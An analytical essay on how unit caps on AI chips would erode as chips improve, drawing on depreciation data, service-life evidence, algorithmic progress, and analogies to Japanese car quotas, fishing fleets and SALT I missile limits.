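
CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius rent out AI chips as their main business. The other four also run many ordinary servers, and their depreciation schedules partly reflect experience with those servers. Alphabet lengthened its schedule from four years to six at the start of 2023, weeks after the release of ChatGPT. *The Useful Life Question* reports that the change reduced Alphabet's depreciation for that year by $3.9 billion.

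In January 2025, however, Amazon cut the accounting life of some servers and networking equipment from six years to five, a year after raising it from five. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attribute the cut to faster technological development, particularly in AI. SiliconANGLE overlooked the cut and still gave six years for Amazon that November, although it expected the industry to settle on five.

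In the same month as Amazon's cut, Meta raised its estimate of server life from 5 years to 5.5. This lowered its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. Calcalist reports that Meta has also extended some non-AI servers to seven years. Both companies buy large numbers of Nvidia chips, yet they changed their estimates in opposite directions, so these accounting estimates are weak evidence of how long a chip will actually stay in service.

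### The dispute over depreciation

In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, accused large technology companies of stretching their depreciation schedules to inflate profits. Ma reports that Burry estimated they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Burry and Kshirsagar both consider a schedule of two or three years realistic. Kshirsagar, whose main concern is competition, argues that long schedules help the largest companies sell AI services cheaply until their customers find it hard to leave.

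Nvidia replied that real-world evidence and usage support the industry's estimate of four to six years. Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips, and Burry's fund had disclosed options that would gain value if Nvidia's shares fell.

Burry's case fits an earlier remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to Shine's *AI's US$400b problem*, Huang said in March 2025 that nobody wanted the previous generation once Blackwell was out, and that there were few circumstances in which Hopper was fine. But Epoch AI's sales data show that sales of the H100 and H200, which are Hopper chips, rose in the quarter after April 2025, when Blackwell already made up nearly 70% of Nvidia's data-centre computing revenue.

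Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates concludes that AI hardware loses its value in about three years. His figures, reported in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026), show an H100 making a profit of $36,000 in its second year and a loss of more than $4,400 in its fourth. He attributes this to newer chips that do more work per watt, and accepts that the old ones could physically run much longer.

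Brightman's result depends on unusually high early prices. To make a profit of $36,000 in a year, an H100 must bring in more than $4.10 every hour, about twice its rental price in late 2025. Brightman also subtracts the purchase price and the cost of capital, which is appropriate for an investor deciding whether to buy a chip. But the owner of a four-year-old chip has already spent that money, and gains by running it as long as the income exceeds the running cost, even if the chip was a poor investment.

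Alpine Macro's analysts make a similar case for old chips. Ma quotes their view that in running models, "chip quantity can substitute for cutting-edge quality". They expect demand for running models to grow much faster than demand for training, and say Chinese buyers will take older chips because China has too few good ones. They also say Google still runs TPUs that are seven or eight years old at full capacity. This is good evidence that some chips can last that long, but it doesn't show how many of the original TPUs survive.

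### What older chips earn

Rental prices show more directly whether customers still want old chips. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, a follow-up to Kshirsagar's first article, reports that on 17 December 2025 an H100 rented for $2.10 an hour and an A100 for $1.35. The H100 had once rented for more than $8 an hour. The article concludes that rents have fallen to little more than operating costs, so owners charge almost nothing for the hardware itself.

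Electricity accounts for only a small part of these rents. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws twice its rated power and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an A100 uses about 8 cents of electricity an hour and an H100 about 14 cents. An A100 rented out for every hour of the year would bring in about $11,800, and Epoch AI estimates that A100s sold for $10,000 to $15,000 in 2022 and 2023. Owners also pay for buildings, staff and repairs, and they lose income when chips sit idle. Even so, an owner with spare room and power would have little reason to unplug a working A100 at these prices.

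The A100 also holds its value better than its speed would suggest. It rents for 64% of the H100's price but has only 32% of its 16-bit speed. Its memory bandwidth is 60% of the H100's, much closer to the rent ratio. This is consistent with customers renting older chips largely to run models, which often depends more on memory than on arithmetic.

Princeton CITP doubts that demand for used chips can last, because the market for them is much smaller than the market for new ones and a glut of new chips would drive down the price of old ones. Used chips also need a data centre with power, cooling and skilled staff, so many potential buyers are companies that already have old chips of their own. Epoch AI assumes that resale prices fall 30% a year, which roughly matches reports that A100s and H100s sold for half their original price after two years.

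The argument about electricity supply is stronger. When a data centre cannot get more power, every old chip uses electricity that a newer one could turn into more work. Goedecke cites the B100, a Blackwell chip that reportedly draws twice as much power as an A100 and does five times as much work. An owner who replaces two A100s with one B100 uses the same power and gets 2.5 times the output. That could be a good reason to retire the A100s while they still make money.

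### When owners retire chips

Public evidence of how long owners have actually kept their chips is limited to a few cases:

| System | Chips | Time in service |
|---|---|---|
| Titan | 18,688 Nvidia GPUs | 2012 to 2019, about 7 years |
| Summit | More than 27,000 V100s | 2018 to 2024, about 6 years |
| Amazon's A100 servers | A100s | None retired by February 2026, more than 5 years after the chip's launch |
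| Google's oldest TPUs in use | Early TPUs | 7 to 8 years and continuing |

Titan and Summit were public research machines at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which had less reason than an AI company to upgrade with each new generation. Titan could have kept running, but Goedecke explains that the money and maintenance work were better used on Summit. The head of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, made the statement about the A100 servers. Goedecke treats it with some caution because AWS might have kept its servers running by replacing broken chips with spares.

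These cases suggest that three to five years is a better estimate of a chip's time in demanding work than of its full service life. When chips are scarce, five to seven years looks more realistic. A company that cannot buy all the computing power it wants will keep its old chips running alongside new ones. In Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li said that the company kept underestimating its computing needs even as it rapidly added capacity. Its contractual commitments, largely for cloud services and infrastructure, rose by $107 billion that quarter. Russia similarly returned T-62s to service because its army was losing newer tanks faster than factories could replace them.

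If chips became plentiful while electricity stayed scarce, owners would retire their chips earlier. A forecast of retirement dates therefore has to account for the supply of chips and electricity as well as failure rates.

Service life matters most under a cap on the number of chips held, because once the cap is reached, a new chip can be added only when an old one leaves the count. The rules determine when a chip leaves the count. The CFE ceilings included tanks in storage, and if a chip cap likewise included stored chips, unplugging one would not make room for another. Selling a chip to another company would make room under a company's cap, but under a national cap the chip would have to leave the country or become unusable.

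Old chips now supply a shrinking share of computing power even if nobody retires them. Epoch AI estimates that the V100's generation supplied more than 90% of the computing power of Nvidia's installed AI chips in early 2020 and about 2% by the end of 2024, mainly because buyers added so many newer chips. Once a cap was full, owners could no longer keep an A100 and add a newer chip beside it, so they would probably retire old chips sooner than they do now.

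## How much computing power a fixed number of chips allows over time

A party that has filled every slot under its cap can still gain computing power by swapping old chips for faster ones. This is the basis of the erosion argument, the main argument against a generation-blind cap. It has five premises:

1. The cap counts every AI chip as one.
2. New chips do more work than old ones.
3. An owner who retires a chip may put a new one in its slot.
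4. Owners replace most of their chips within a few years.
5. The purpose of the cap is to limit computing power.

If all five are true, the cap permits more computing power every year, although its number never changes and nobody breaks the rule.

### Testing the premises

By definition, a cap that ignores chip generation counts a new chip the same as an old one. A treaty could instead give faster chips more weight, but it would then limit computing power rather than the number of chips.

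There is strong evidence that new chips are better, and the argument does not depend on a particular rate of improvement. If improvement slowed from Rahman's 36% a year to 15%, replacing every chip in a fleet after five years would still double its computing power. The relevant rate is how quickly the chips a party can buy are improving. Huawei's chips also improved quickly, although US export controls cut the company off from the most advanced chip factories. Epoch AI's sales estimates imply that the average Huawei AI chip supplied about 0.40 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2024 and 0.66 a year later, as the company moved from its Ascend 910B to the 910C. Epoch AI warns that its Huawei figures are rough.

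Negotiators have the most control over refilling. The CFE Treaty allowed it, but a chip treaty could forbid owners from replacing retired chips. Suppose a fleet's chips are spread evenly between new and six years old, performance has been doubling every 2.3 years, and owners retire each chip at six years. After three years without refilling, half the chips are gone, but the fleet keeps about 71% of its computing power because the oldest and weakest chips are retired first. After six years, no chips are left. A ban on refilling therefore prevents newer chips from eroding the cap by phasing out the whole fleet. A government that wants to hold AI computing at its present level has to allow some refilling.

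Replacement of old chips matters much more under a cap than without one. When Epoch AI estimates the world's total AI computing capacity, it ignores retired chips, because sales are growing far faster than old chips wear out. Under a full cap, computing power would grow only when owners replaced old chips with more powerful ones, and few owners are likely to keep a chip for more than about seven years.

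A cap on chip numbers can still serve its purpose as computing power grows if that purpose is to keep two rivals level. If each is allowed 100,000 chips and both buy the same ones, they stay equal while the computing power of both rises. The equal ceilings for NATO and the Warsaw Pact worked this way. The rivals don't stay equal if one can get more powerful chips than the other. By Epoch AI's figures, 100,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips provide as much computing power as about 253,000 H100s, while 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips provide as much as about 77,000.

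A cap could also be meant mainly to help inspectors track where chips are, and it would still serve that purpose as each chip became more powerful. It would work less well as a limit on electricity use, because newer chips draw more power.

Most proposed caps on AI chips are meant to limit what developers can do with them, so the fifth premise usually holds. How quickly a cap loosens then depends on how fast chips improve and how long owners keep them.

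### The computing power of a renewed fleet

Let *d* be the time in which the performance of new chips doubles, and let *L* be the age at which owners replace a chip. A chip of age *a* has 2<sup>−*a*/*d*</sup> times the performance of a new one. If the doubling time is 2.3 years, a 2.3-year-old chip has half the performance of a new one, and a 4.6-year-old chip has a quarter.

Suppose an owner replaces the same number of chips every month and always retires the oldest. After *L* years, the ages are spread evenly between zero and *L*. The fleet's average performance, as a fraction of a new chip's, is the average of 2<sup>−*a*/*d*</sup> over those ages:

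$$\frac{1}{L}\int_0^L 2^{-a/d}\,da \;=\; \left(1-2^{-L/d}\right)\frac{d}{L\ln 2}$$

The next table gives the result for two doubling times, Rahman's 2.3 years and the 1.5 years that Epoch AI found for leading supercomputers. The lag is the age of a chip whose performance equals the fleet's average.

| Age at replacement | Average performance, *d* = 2.3 | Lag, *d* = 2.3 | Average performance, *d* = 1.5 | Lag, *d* = 1.5 |
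|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 58% of a new chip | 1.8 years | 46% of a new chip | 1.7 years |
| 6 years | 46% | 2.6 years | 34% | 2.3 years |
| 30 years | 11% | 7.3 years | 7% | 5.7 years |

Suppose a cap allows 100,000 chips, a new chip initially supplies 2.5 H100-equivalents, and the computing power of new chips doubles every 2.3 years. An owner who replaces chips after four years has about 145,000 H100-equivalents, and one who replaces them after six years has about 116,000. After another 2.3 years, each fleet's computing power has doubled, to about 290,000 and 231,000 H100-equivalents.

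Once the ages of the chips have settled, the fleet's computing power is a constant fraction, given by the formula, of an amount that doubles every *d* years, so it also doubles every *d* years. Service life determines how far the fleet trails behind new chips but does not affect the long-run growth rate. The owner who replaces chips at six years reaches each level of computing power about nine months after the owner who replaces them at four. A rule that made everyone keep chips two years longer would therefore cause a one-time delay of about nine months.

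Under a cap on yearly purchases, keeping chips longer raises total computing power. An importer that buys 100,000 chips a year and keeps each for four years has 400,000 chips, which together do the work of about 232,000 new ones. If it keeps each for six years, it has 600,000 chips, which do the work of about 277,000 new ones, or about a fifth more. Under a cap on holdings, extending service life from four to six years instead lowers computing power by about a fifth. Under either cap, the total doubles every *d* years.

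Real fleets change less smoothly than the formula implies, since chips improve in jumps and companies buy in bursts. Also, if a fleet had been growing quickly before the cap, most of its chips would be new. Suppose total computing power had been growing 2.5-fold a year and performance per chip 1.36-fold. The number of chips would then have been growing about 1.84-fold a year. If owners kept every chip for exactly five years, they would retire only about 12% of the chips in the first two years of the cap.

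| Time since the cap began | Computing power, start = 1 |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 |
| 4 years | 2.4 |
| 5 years | 4.7 |

Almost two-thirds of the increase comes in the fifth year, when the chips bought just before the cap reach the end of their lives and are replaced. After five years, every slot holds a chip five years newer than the one it held at the start, so total computing power has grown by five years of chip progress, whatever the original mix of ages. In a review after two years, the cap would look far tighter than it would turn out to be. If owners replaced their chips early, the increase would come sooner.

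### Why the same rule worked for tanks

A fleet that starts out entirely new shows the effect of a long service life most clearly. If chips last *L* years, the owner replaces 1/*L* of the fleet each year with the latest model. The table shows the fleet's total computing power as a multiple of its starting level, assuming new models double in performance every 2.3 years.

| Years since the start | Replacement over 4 years | Replacement over 6 years | Replacement over 30 years |
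|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 11.8 | 9.4 | 2.8 |

After six years, a fleet on the 30-year schedule is only about 1.4 times as powerful as at the start, because 80% of it is still original. A fleet on the four-year schedule is 3.5 times as powerful. If chips lasted as long as tanks, the computing power allowed under a cap could stay close to its original level for the length of a typical political agreement.

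By the tenth year, even the fleet whose chips last 30 years has nearly tripled its computing power, and its growth is speeding up as the newest models provide more of that power. Once all the original chips have been replaced, its computing power grows as fast as that of the other fleets and stays about five and a half years behind that of the fleet whose chips last four years.

Tanks also improved slowly. No single number measures a tank's quality, but suppose each new model were 2% better than the previous year's. Over six years, a fleet replaced on a 30-year cycle would then become about 1% more powerful, and one replaced on a four-year cycle about 8%. A numerical limit therefore stays effective when improvement is slow, even if turnover is fast. When improvement is fast, a long service life only delays its effect. The negotiators of 1990 were limiting tanks that improved slowly and stayed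 in service for a long time, so they had little reason to write quality into the ceilings.

### What the cap still prevents

A capped fleet can gain computing power over time and still have much less than an uncapped one. AI computing power has grown largely because companies buy more chips each year, and a unit cap stops that. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for H100s.

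If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, total installed computing power will eventually grow at the same pace, or about 98-fold over five years. A capped fleet in which each chip improves 1.36-fold a year would grow only about 4.7-fold over the same period, leaving it with about one twenty-first of the computing power it would have had without the cap.

The result depends heavily on how fast a single chip improves:

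| Yearly improvement per chip | Growth under the cap in 5 years | Growth without a cap in 5 years | Reduction due to the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.36-fold | 4.7-fold | 98-fold | 21-fold |
| 1.6-fold | 10-fold | 98-fold | 9-fold |
| 1.8-fold | 19-fold | 98-fold | 5-fold |

A cap also delays growth in computing power. A capped fleet whose computing power grows 1.36-fold a year needs about three years to gain what an uncapped fleet gains in one. At 1.6-fold a year, it needs about two. For a government that wants more time to develop safety measures, tripling the time is a substantial benefit, even though the limit on computing power keeps rising.

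This is a serious objection to the erosion argument, which shows that a unit cap can't hold computing power at a fixed level, but not that the cap is useless. Rejecting a unit cap because chips keep improving, and having no limit instead, gives up most of the possible reduction.

The 98-fold figure is less certain than the 4.7-fold one because it depends on companies finding the money, factories and electricity for five more years of growth at the recent pace. If growth without a cap slowed to 1.8-fold a year, the five-year total would be about 19-fold, and a cap would reduce it by a factor of only four. A cap has the most effect when the industry would otherwise be adding chips quickly, and none if the number of chips would have stopped growing anyway.

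### More chips or better chips

Growth in the number of chips and growth in performance per chip multiply each other. If a company buys twice as many chips and each is twice as fast, its computing power quadruples, and each change accounts for half of the growth. In general, the share due to better chips is the logarithm of the growth per chip divided by the logarithm of the total growth:

$$\frac{\ln 1.36}{\ln 2.5} \approx 0.34 \qquad\qquad \frac{\ln 1.6}{\ln 2.5} \approx 0.51$$

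Better chips account for between a third and a half of the growth, depending on which estimate of chip improvement is right, and a cap on the number of chips blocks the rest.

Records of large AI supercomputers support the upper figure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiles data on more than 500 of these systems from 2019 to 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year. Chip sales grew at the same rate, but this is a coincidence, since the estimates cover different periods and kinds of hardware. The newsletter Superintelligence reports in *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months* that the number of chips per system grew 1.6-fold a year. Performance per chip grew at the same rate, so the two contributed equally to the growth in system performance.

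Sales figures allow a second check. Epoch AI has estimates for Nvidia and Google that go back to 2022, broken down by model. Adding up the models for the same quarter of three successive years gives these totals:

| Third quarter of | Chips sold | H100-equivalents sold | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 660,000 | 394,000 | 0.60 |
| 2024 | 1,624,000 | 1,015,000 | 0.62 |
| 2025 | 1,813,000 | 3,169,000 | 1.75 |

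The averages for 2023 and 2024 are below one because they include many smaller TPUs from Google and weaker chips that Nvidia made for China. Over the two years, the number of chips sold per quarter grew 2.7-fold and their average performance grew 2.9-fold, so better chips again account for about half of the growth in computing power sold per quarter.

From 2023 to 2024, buyers wanted as many Hopper chips as they could get, and about 95% of the growth came from more chips. From 2024 to 2025, Nvidia's customers switched to Blackwell, and about 90% of the growth came from better chips. Including AMD, Amazon and Huawei, for which the estimates begin in 2024, lowers the 90% figure only to about 83%.

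A production cap that froze the two companies' quarterly chip sales at their 2023 level would have blocked nearly all of the next year's growth. The same cap imposed a year later would have appeared to do almost nothing, because the computing power sold per quarter could still have risen 2.8-fold without an increase in the number of chips. A single year is therefore a poor test of whether a unit cap works.

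These H100-equivalents are based on peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Rahman's figure of 36% is for 16-bit arithmetic and misses some of the gains in the 8-bit measure, so 1.6-fold a year is probably the better estimate. At that rate, a unit cap would block about half of the growth rather than two-thirds.

Total computing power also differs from the amount used to train one model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, twice the growth rate of chip sales. It attributes this growth to more chips working in parallel, longer training runs and better chips. A cap on the total number of chips in a country doesn't directly limit any of these for a single developer. A developer that trains on 100,000 of a country's million chips could use 200,000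 for its next model without adding to the country's count. Until one developer is using all the chips, the largest training runs can grow faster than the fleet's total computing power.

### Better algorithms

The same computing power also achieves more each year because researchers find better ways to design and train models. They often measure this algorithmic progress by how much less compute it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. If one model takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and an equally capable model takes 10²⁵ FLOP a year later, algorithmic efficiency has improved sixfold.

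Each year, better methods cut the training compute needed for the same capability to about a sixth, according to Epoch AI's summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025). Most AI tests become too easy within a few years to allow long-run comparisons, so Ho and colleagues combined many tests into a single scale that measures both the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models. They then compared ability with training compute to separate the effect of more computing from the effect of better methods.

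Other estimates of algorithmic progress range widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues of about threefold a year for 2012 to 2023, which covers only the first stage of training. The post itself estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, based on the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute up to that time. A reader on LessWrong objects that this result comes mainly from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of computing to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with much less computing even without much real progress. That makes sixfold the safer figure, though it is still an average over very different models.

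Gains from hardware and algorithms multiply, as *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) pointed out, and their product is often called effective compute. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, effective compute grows about 15-fold a year without a cap (2.5 × 6) and about eightfold with one (1.36 × 6).

| What is growing | Growth per year without a cap | Growth per year with a cap | Time a capped fleet needs for one year of uncapped growth |
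|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power alone | 2.5-fold | 1.36-fold | 3.0 years |
| With threefold algorithmic progress | 7.5-fold | 4.1-fold | 1.4 years |
| With sixfold algorithmic progress | 15-fold | 8.2-fold | 1.3 years |

After five years the capped fleet still has one twenty-first of the effective compute of the uncapped one, because better algorithms help both equally. However, a cap that triples the time needed for a given gain in raw computing power adds only about a third to the time needed for the same gain in effective compute. Better algorithms therefore weaken every limit on hardware, including limits on total FLOP/s. Improvements in chips further weaken a cap that counts chips regardless of their generation.

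Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 show that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

At half their peak speed, 10,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under eight months, and 100,000 can in a little over three weeks. A cap of 100,000 chips would not have prevented anyone with Anthropic's methods from training those models, even if every chip had been a Hopper from 2022. The models took more computing in total than their final training runs, because developing the methods also required many experiments.

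Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lesson for regulation from the same figures is that computing power tracks the progress of frontier AI less closely than outsiders expect, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expects progress to speed up further as AI takes over more research on algorithms, even if training runs barely grow. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so its figures may be lower than theirs.

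*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, since dangerous models might soon fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, and that the most capable ones may have used more. That is a fair point, but if the computing power needed falls sixfold each year, a model that takes 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP this year will take 10²⁶ next year.

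A cap could also slow algorithmic progress, because many new methods help only in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a model design that saves almost no compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If a cap stopped training runs from growing, developers would gain less from such methods. Davidson thinks this effect would probably slow only slightly a software intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps improving its own software ever faster on the same hardware.

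Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress depends on research labour and on the computing power available for experiments:

$$\text{software progress} \;\propto\; \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{R\&D compute}^{0.45}$$

Under this formula, a developer with the same research labour but one twenty-first of the computing power for experiments would make software progress about a quarter as fast. The cap would then reduce effective compute by much more than a factor of 21 over the following years. Tadepalli concludes that the importance of experiments is a reason to favour rules that restrict computing for research.

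The exponents are a modelling choice. A capped developer could also protect its research by taking chips from other uses. There may be many such chips, since Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI. A cap on a whole country's chips would begin to slow experiments only when developers could no longer outbid the other users of those chips.

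## Why a limit on numbers speeds up replacement, and who gains from it

Without a cap, an owner keeps an old AI chip for as long as it earns more than it costs to run. Under a cap on the number of chips held, the old chip also takes up a slot that a better one could fill, so owners at their limit have a reason to scrap chips that still make money. Those who can buy the best new chips gain the most, which matters when one party to an agreement has much better chips than the other.

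### When it pays to scrap a working chip

Suppose an old chip does $10,000 worth of work a year and costs $2,000 a year to run. A new chip does 2.3 times as much work and costs $4,000 a year to run. Its purchase price is $40,000, or $10,000 a year spread over four years. These figures are invented, but the price is close to the roughly $40,000 that Epoch AI gives for Nvidia's B300.

| Per year | Old chip | New chip |
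|---|---|---|
| Income | $10,000 | $23,000 |
| Running cost | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Purchase cost | Already paid | $10,000 |
| Left over | $8,000 | $9,000 |

Without a cap, the owner runs both chips and has $17,000 left over. Switching off the old chip would save money only once its income fell below $2,000 a year, which would take about four years if the price of computing fell by a third each year. Under a full cap, the owner can run only one of them. The new chip leaves $9,000 and the old one $8,000, so the owner scraps the old chip now, even though it still works.

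A difference of $1,000 is small, but it grows as the cap makes computing scarcer and customers pay more for it. If *v* is the yearly value of the old chip's work in dollars, replacement pays when

$$2.3v - 14{,}000 > v - 2{,}000, \qquad\text{that is, when } v \text{ exceeds about } 9{,}230.$$

| Value of the old chip's work | Left over from the old chip | Left over from the new chip | Gain from replacement |
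|---|---|---|---|
| $6,100 | $4,100 | About $0 | −$4,100 |
| $10,000 | $8,000 | $9,000 | $1,000 |
| $15,000 | $13,000 | $20,500 | $7,500 |
| $20,000 | $18,000 | $32,000 | $14,000 |

The first row describes a market where anyone can buy as many new chips as they like. Competition would push the price of computing down until a new chip just covered its costs, and at that price an owner would keep the old chip even under a cap. The cap starts to speed up replacement when the price is about 50% higher. The price would probably reach that level quickly, because a unit cap would block at least half of the growth in computing power.

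The purchase price keeps owners from replacing chips every few months. An owner who plans to use the new chip for two years instead of four has to recover $20,000 a year, and replacement is then profitable only if *v* exceeds about $16,900. Selling the old chip to a buyer outside the cap would lower that threshold.

Faster replacement gives only a one-time boost. If the performance of new chips doubles every 2.3 years, a fleet replaced every two years has about 1.6 times the computing power of one replaced every six.

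A cap on yearly purchases or production instead slows the replacement of old chips. Keeping an old chip does not count against such a cap, and scarcity raises the income it earns, so its owner keeps it longer.

### Japanese cars under a quota

A limit on numbers also affects which new chips people buy. Suppose one chip costs $10,000 and another costs $25,000 but does twice the work. For the same amount of work, the cheaper chip costs $10,000 and the better one $12,500, so a buyer with plenty of slots chooses the cheaper one. If each slot is worth $10,000, the costs become $20,000 and $17,500, so the buyer chooses the better chip. A 50% tax on chips would instead raise the costs to $15,000 and $18,750, and the buyer would still choose the cheaper chip.

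Japanese carmakers faced a similar choice in the 1980s. From 1981 Japan limited its car exports to the United States, and its trade ministry set a maximum number of cars for each manufacturer. Feenstra (1993), in *Measuring the Welfare Effect of Quality Change*, worked out how such a limit affects a manufacturer's choice of features. Let *z* be the amount of some feature, such as engine power, *f* the benefit that one car gives its buyer, and *g* the cost of making it. The most profitable design satisfies

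$$\frac{f'(z)}{f(z)} = \frac{g'(z)}{g(z)+\lambda},$$

where λ is the value to the manufacturer of permission to export one more car. Without a quota λ is zero, and the manufacturer adds features until one more would raise the benefit and the cost by the same percentage. Under a binding quota λ is positive, so the right-hand side is smaller and it pays to add more. A proportional tariff multiplies *g* and *g′* by the same factor and leaves the choice unchanged.

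To test this, Feenstra used data on the basic version of every Japanese car model imported from 1979 to 1985. He estimated how much weight, size, horsepower, transmission type, power steering and air conditioning each added to the price, and combined these estimates into a quality index.

| | 1980 | 1981 | 1982 | 1983 | 1984 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price index | 100 | 119.8 | 129.1 | 131.6 | 138.8 | 149.0 |
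| Quality index | 100 | 107.4 | 112.8 | 117.4 | 121.3 | 125.8 |
| Extra price per car due to the quota | None | $434 | $707 | $1,085 | $1,096 | $256 |

Quality rose by 26% in five years, which accounts for about half of the price increase. It rose 1.3% in 1980, the year before the quota, and 7.4% in the quota's first year. The 1985 estimate of the extra price is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

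To test whether the cars would have improved as much without the quota, Feenstra (1988), in *Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos*, compared them with Japanese compact trucks, which faced a 25% tariff but no quota. He found substantial upgrading in the cars and no clear change in the trucks, as the theory predicts. Boorstein and Feenstra, in *Quality Upgrading and Its Welfare Cost in U.S. Steel Imports 1969-74*, found that the quality of US steel imports also rose under export restraints from 1969 to 1974, with a shift in the mix of products raising it by 7.4%.

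American buyers valued the extra car features at less than they cost. Feenstra estimates the 1985 loss at about $500 per car, almost a third of the value of the upgrading. A unit cap on chips would cause similar waste, since owners would pay for expensive chips where more of the cheaper ones could do the same work for less.

The quota limited yearly sales, though, so Americans did not have to scrap one car before buying another. They may even have kept old cars longer because new ones cost more. The car studies support the claim that a limit on numbers raises the quality of new units, but they provide no evidence of early scrapping. The improvement was also small compared with progress in chips. At Rahman's rate of 36% a year, AI chips improve by 26% in about nine months without any quota.

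### Fishing boats and missiles

Fisheries managers often limit the number of boats or the days they spend at sea. Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly of the University of British Columbia examined more than 50 studies of how equipment such as GPS, fish finders and acoustic cameras increases what a boat can catch. They found an average increase of about 2% a year, according to SeafoodSource's *Study technological creep doubles commercial fishing capacity every 35 years pressuring stocks*. At that rate, ten boats have the fishing power of twenty after 35 years. *Technological development in fisheries management* gives a higher average of 3.2% a year, which doubles fishing power in about 22 years.

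Pauly complains in a UBC announcement that most scientists who propose fishing policies count boats and ignore this change. A negotiator who counted AI chips and ignored their performance would make the same mistake, but the error would grow about ten times as fast.

The fishing averages measure how fast boats improve, but they don't show that limits on boats caused the improvement. A cap on boats also encourages owners to refit the boats they already have. In The Ubyssey's *'Technological creep' in fishing technology presents resource management challenge*, Palomares describes fitting ten boats from the 1950s with modern equipment. An owner can't rebuild an AI chip in this way, so a cap on chips encourages owners to scrap old chips and buy new ones.

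The missile limits of the 1970s were closer to a cap with slots. In 1972, after the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the United States and the Soviet Union signed a five-year agreement that froze the number of land-based missile launchers and capped those on submarines. Both countries could put better missiles in their existing launchers, and the agreement did not limit warheads.

By 1975 the United States had replaced the single-warhead missiles in 550 silos with the Minuteman III, which carried three warheads. This raised the number of warheads in those silos from 550 to 1,650 without adding launchers. The US Navy replaced the Polaris missiles on 31 submarines with Poseidons, which usually carried about ten warheads each. Later in the decade the Soviet Union deployed land-based missiles with as many as ten warheads.

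A missile with several warheads resembles a chip package with several dies, since both put more into one unit counted under a limit. SALT I allowed countries to add warheads to each missile, but it did not start the practice. The United States began deploying multiple warheads in 1970, two years before the agreement, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. Extra warheads also add little once a country can hit every important target, whereas AI developers have so far found uses for all the computing power they can get.

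### Equal numbers and unequal computing power

Suppose a cap limits two countries to a million AI chips each. One can get chips of 2.3 H100-equivalents, and the other can only get chips of 0.6. At the cap, the first country has 2.3 million H100-equivalents, almost four times the second country's 600,000. Without a cap, the second country could try to match the first with about 3.8 million of its weaker chips.

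Under equal caps, the stronger country's advantage in computing power depends on how many years behind the weaker country's chips are. If the lag is ℓ years, chip performance doubles every *d* years, and both countries renew their fleets at the same rate, the stronger country has 2<sup>ℓ/*d*</sup> times as much computing power. A four-year lag gives a ratio of 3.3 when performance doubles every 2.3 years and 6.3 when it doubles every 1.5 years. The ratio stays constant as long as the lag does, although the absolute difference keeps growing.

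Huawei and Nvidia are the most important current example. Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and US export controls keep its manufacturing partner, SMIC, from buying the machines that print the densest circuits. Its main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the 8-bit speed of the four-year-old H100. Epoch AI estimates the two companies' output for 2026 as follows:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
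|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | 880,000 | 23 million |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.6 | 3.9 |

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip is 6.6 times as powerful, so the total computing power of its chips is about 26 times as large. The computing power figures are based on peak speeds. Huawei's less mature software probably makes the gap wider in practice, although the gap in memory bandwidth is narrower.

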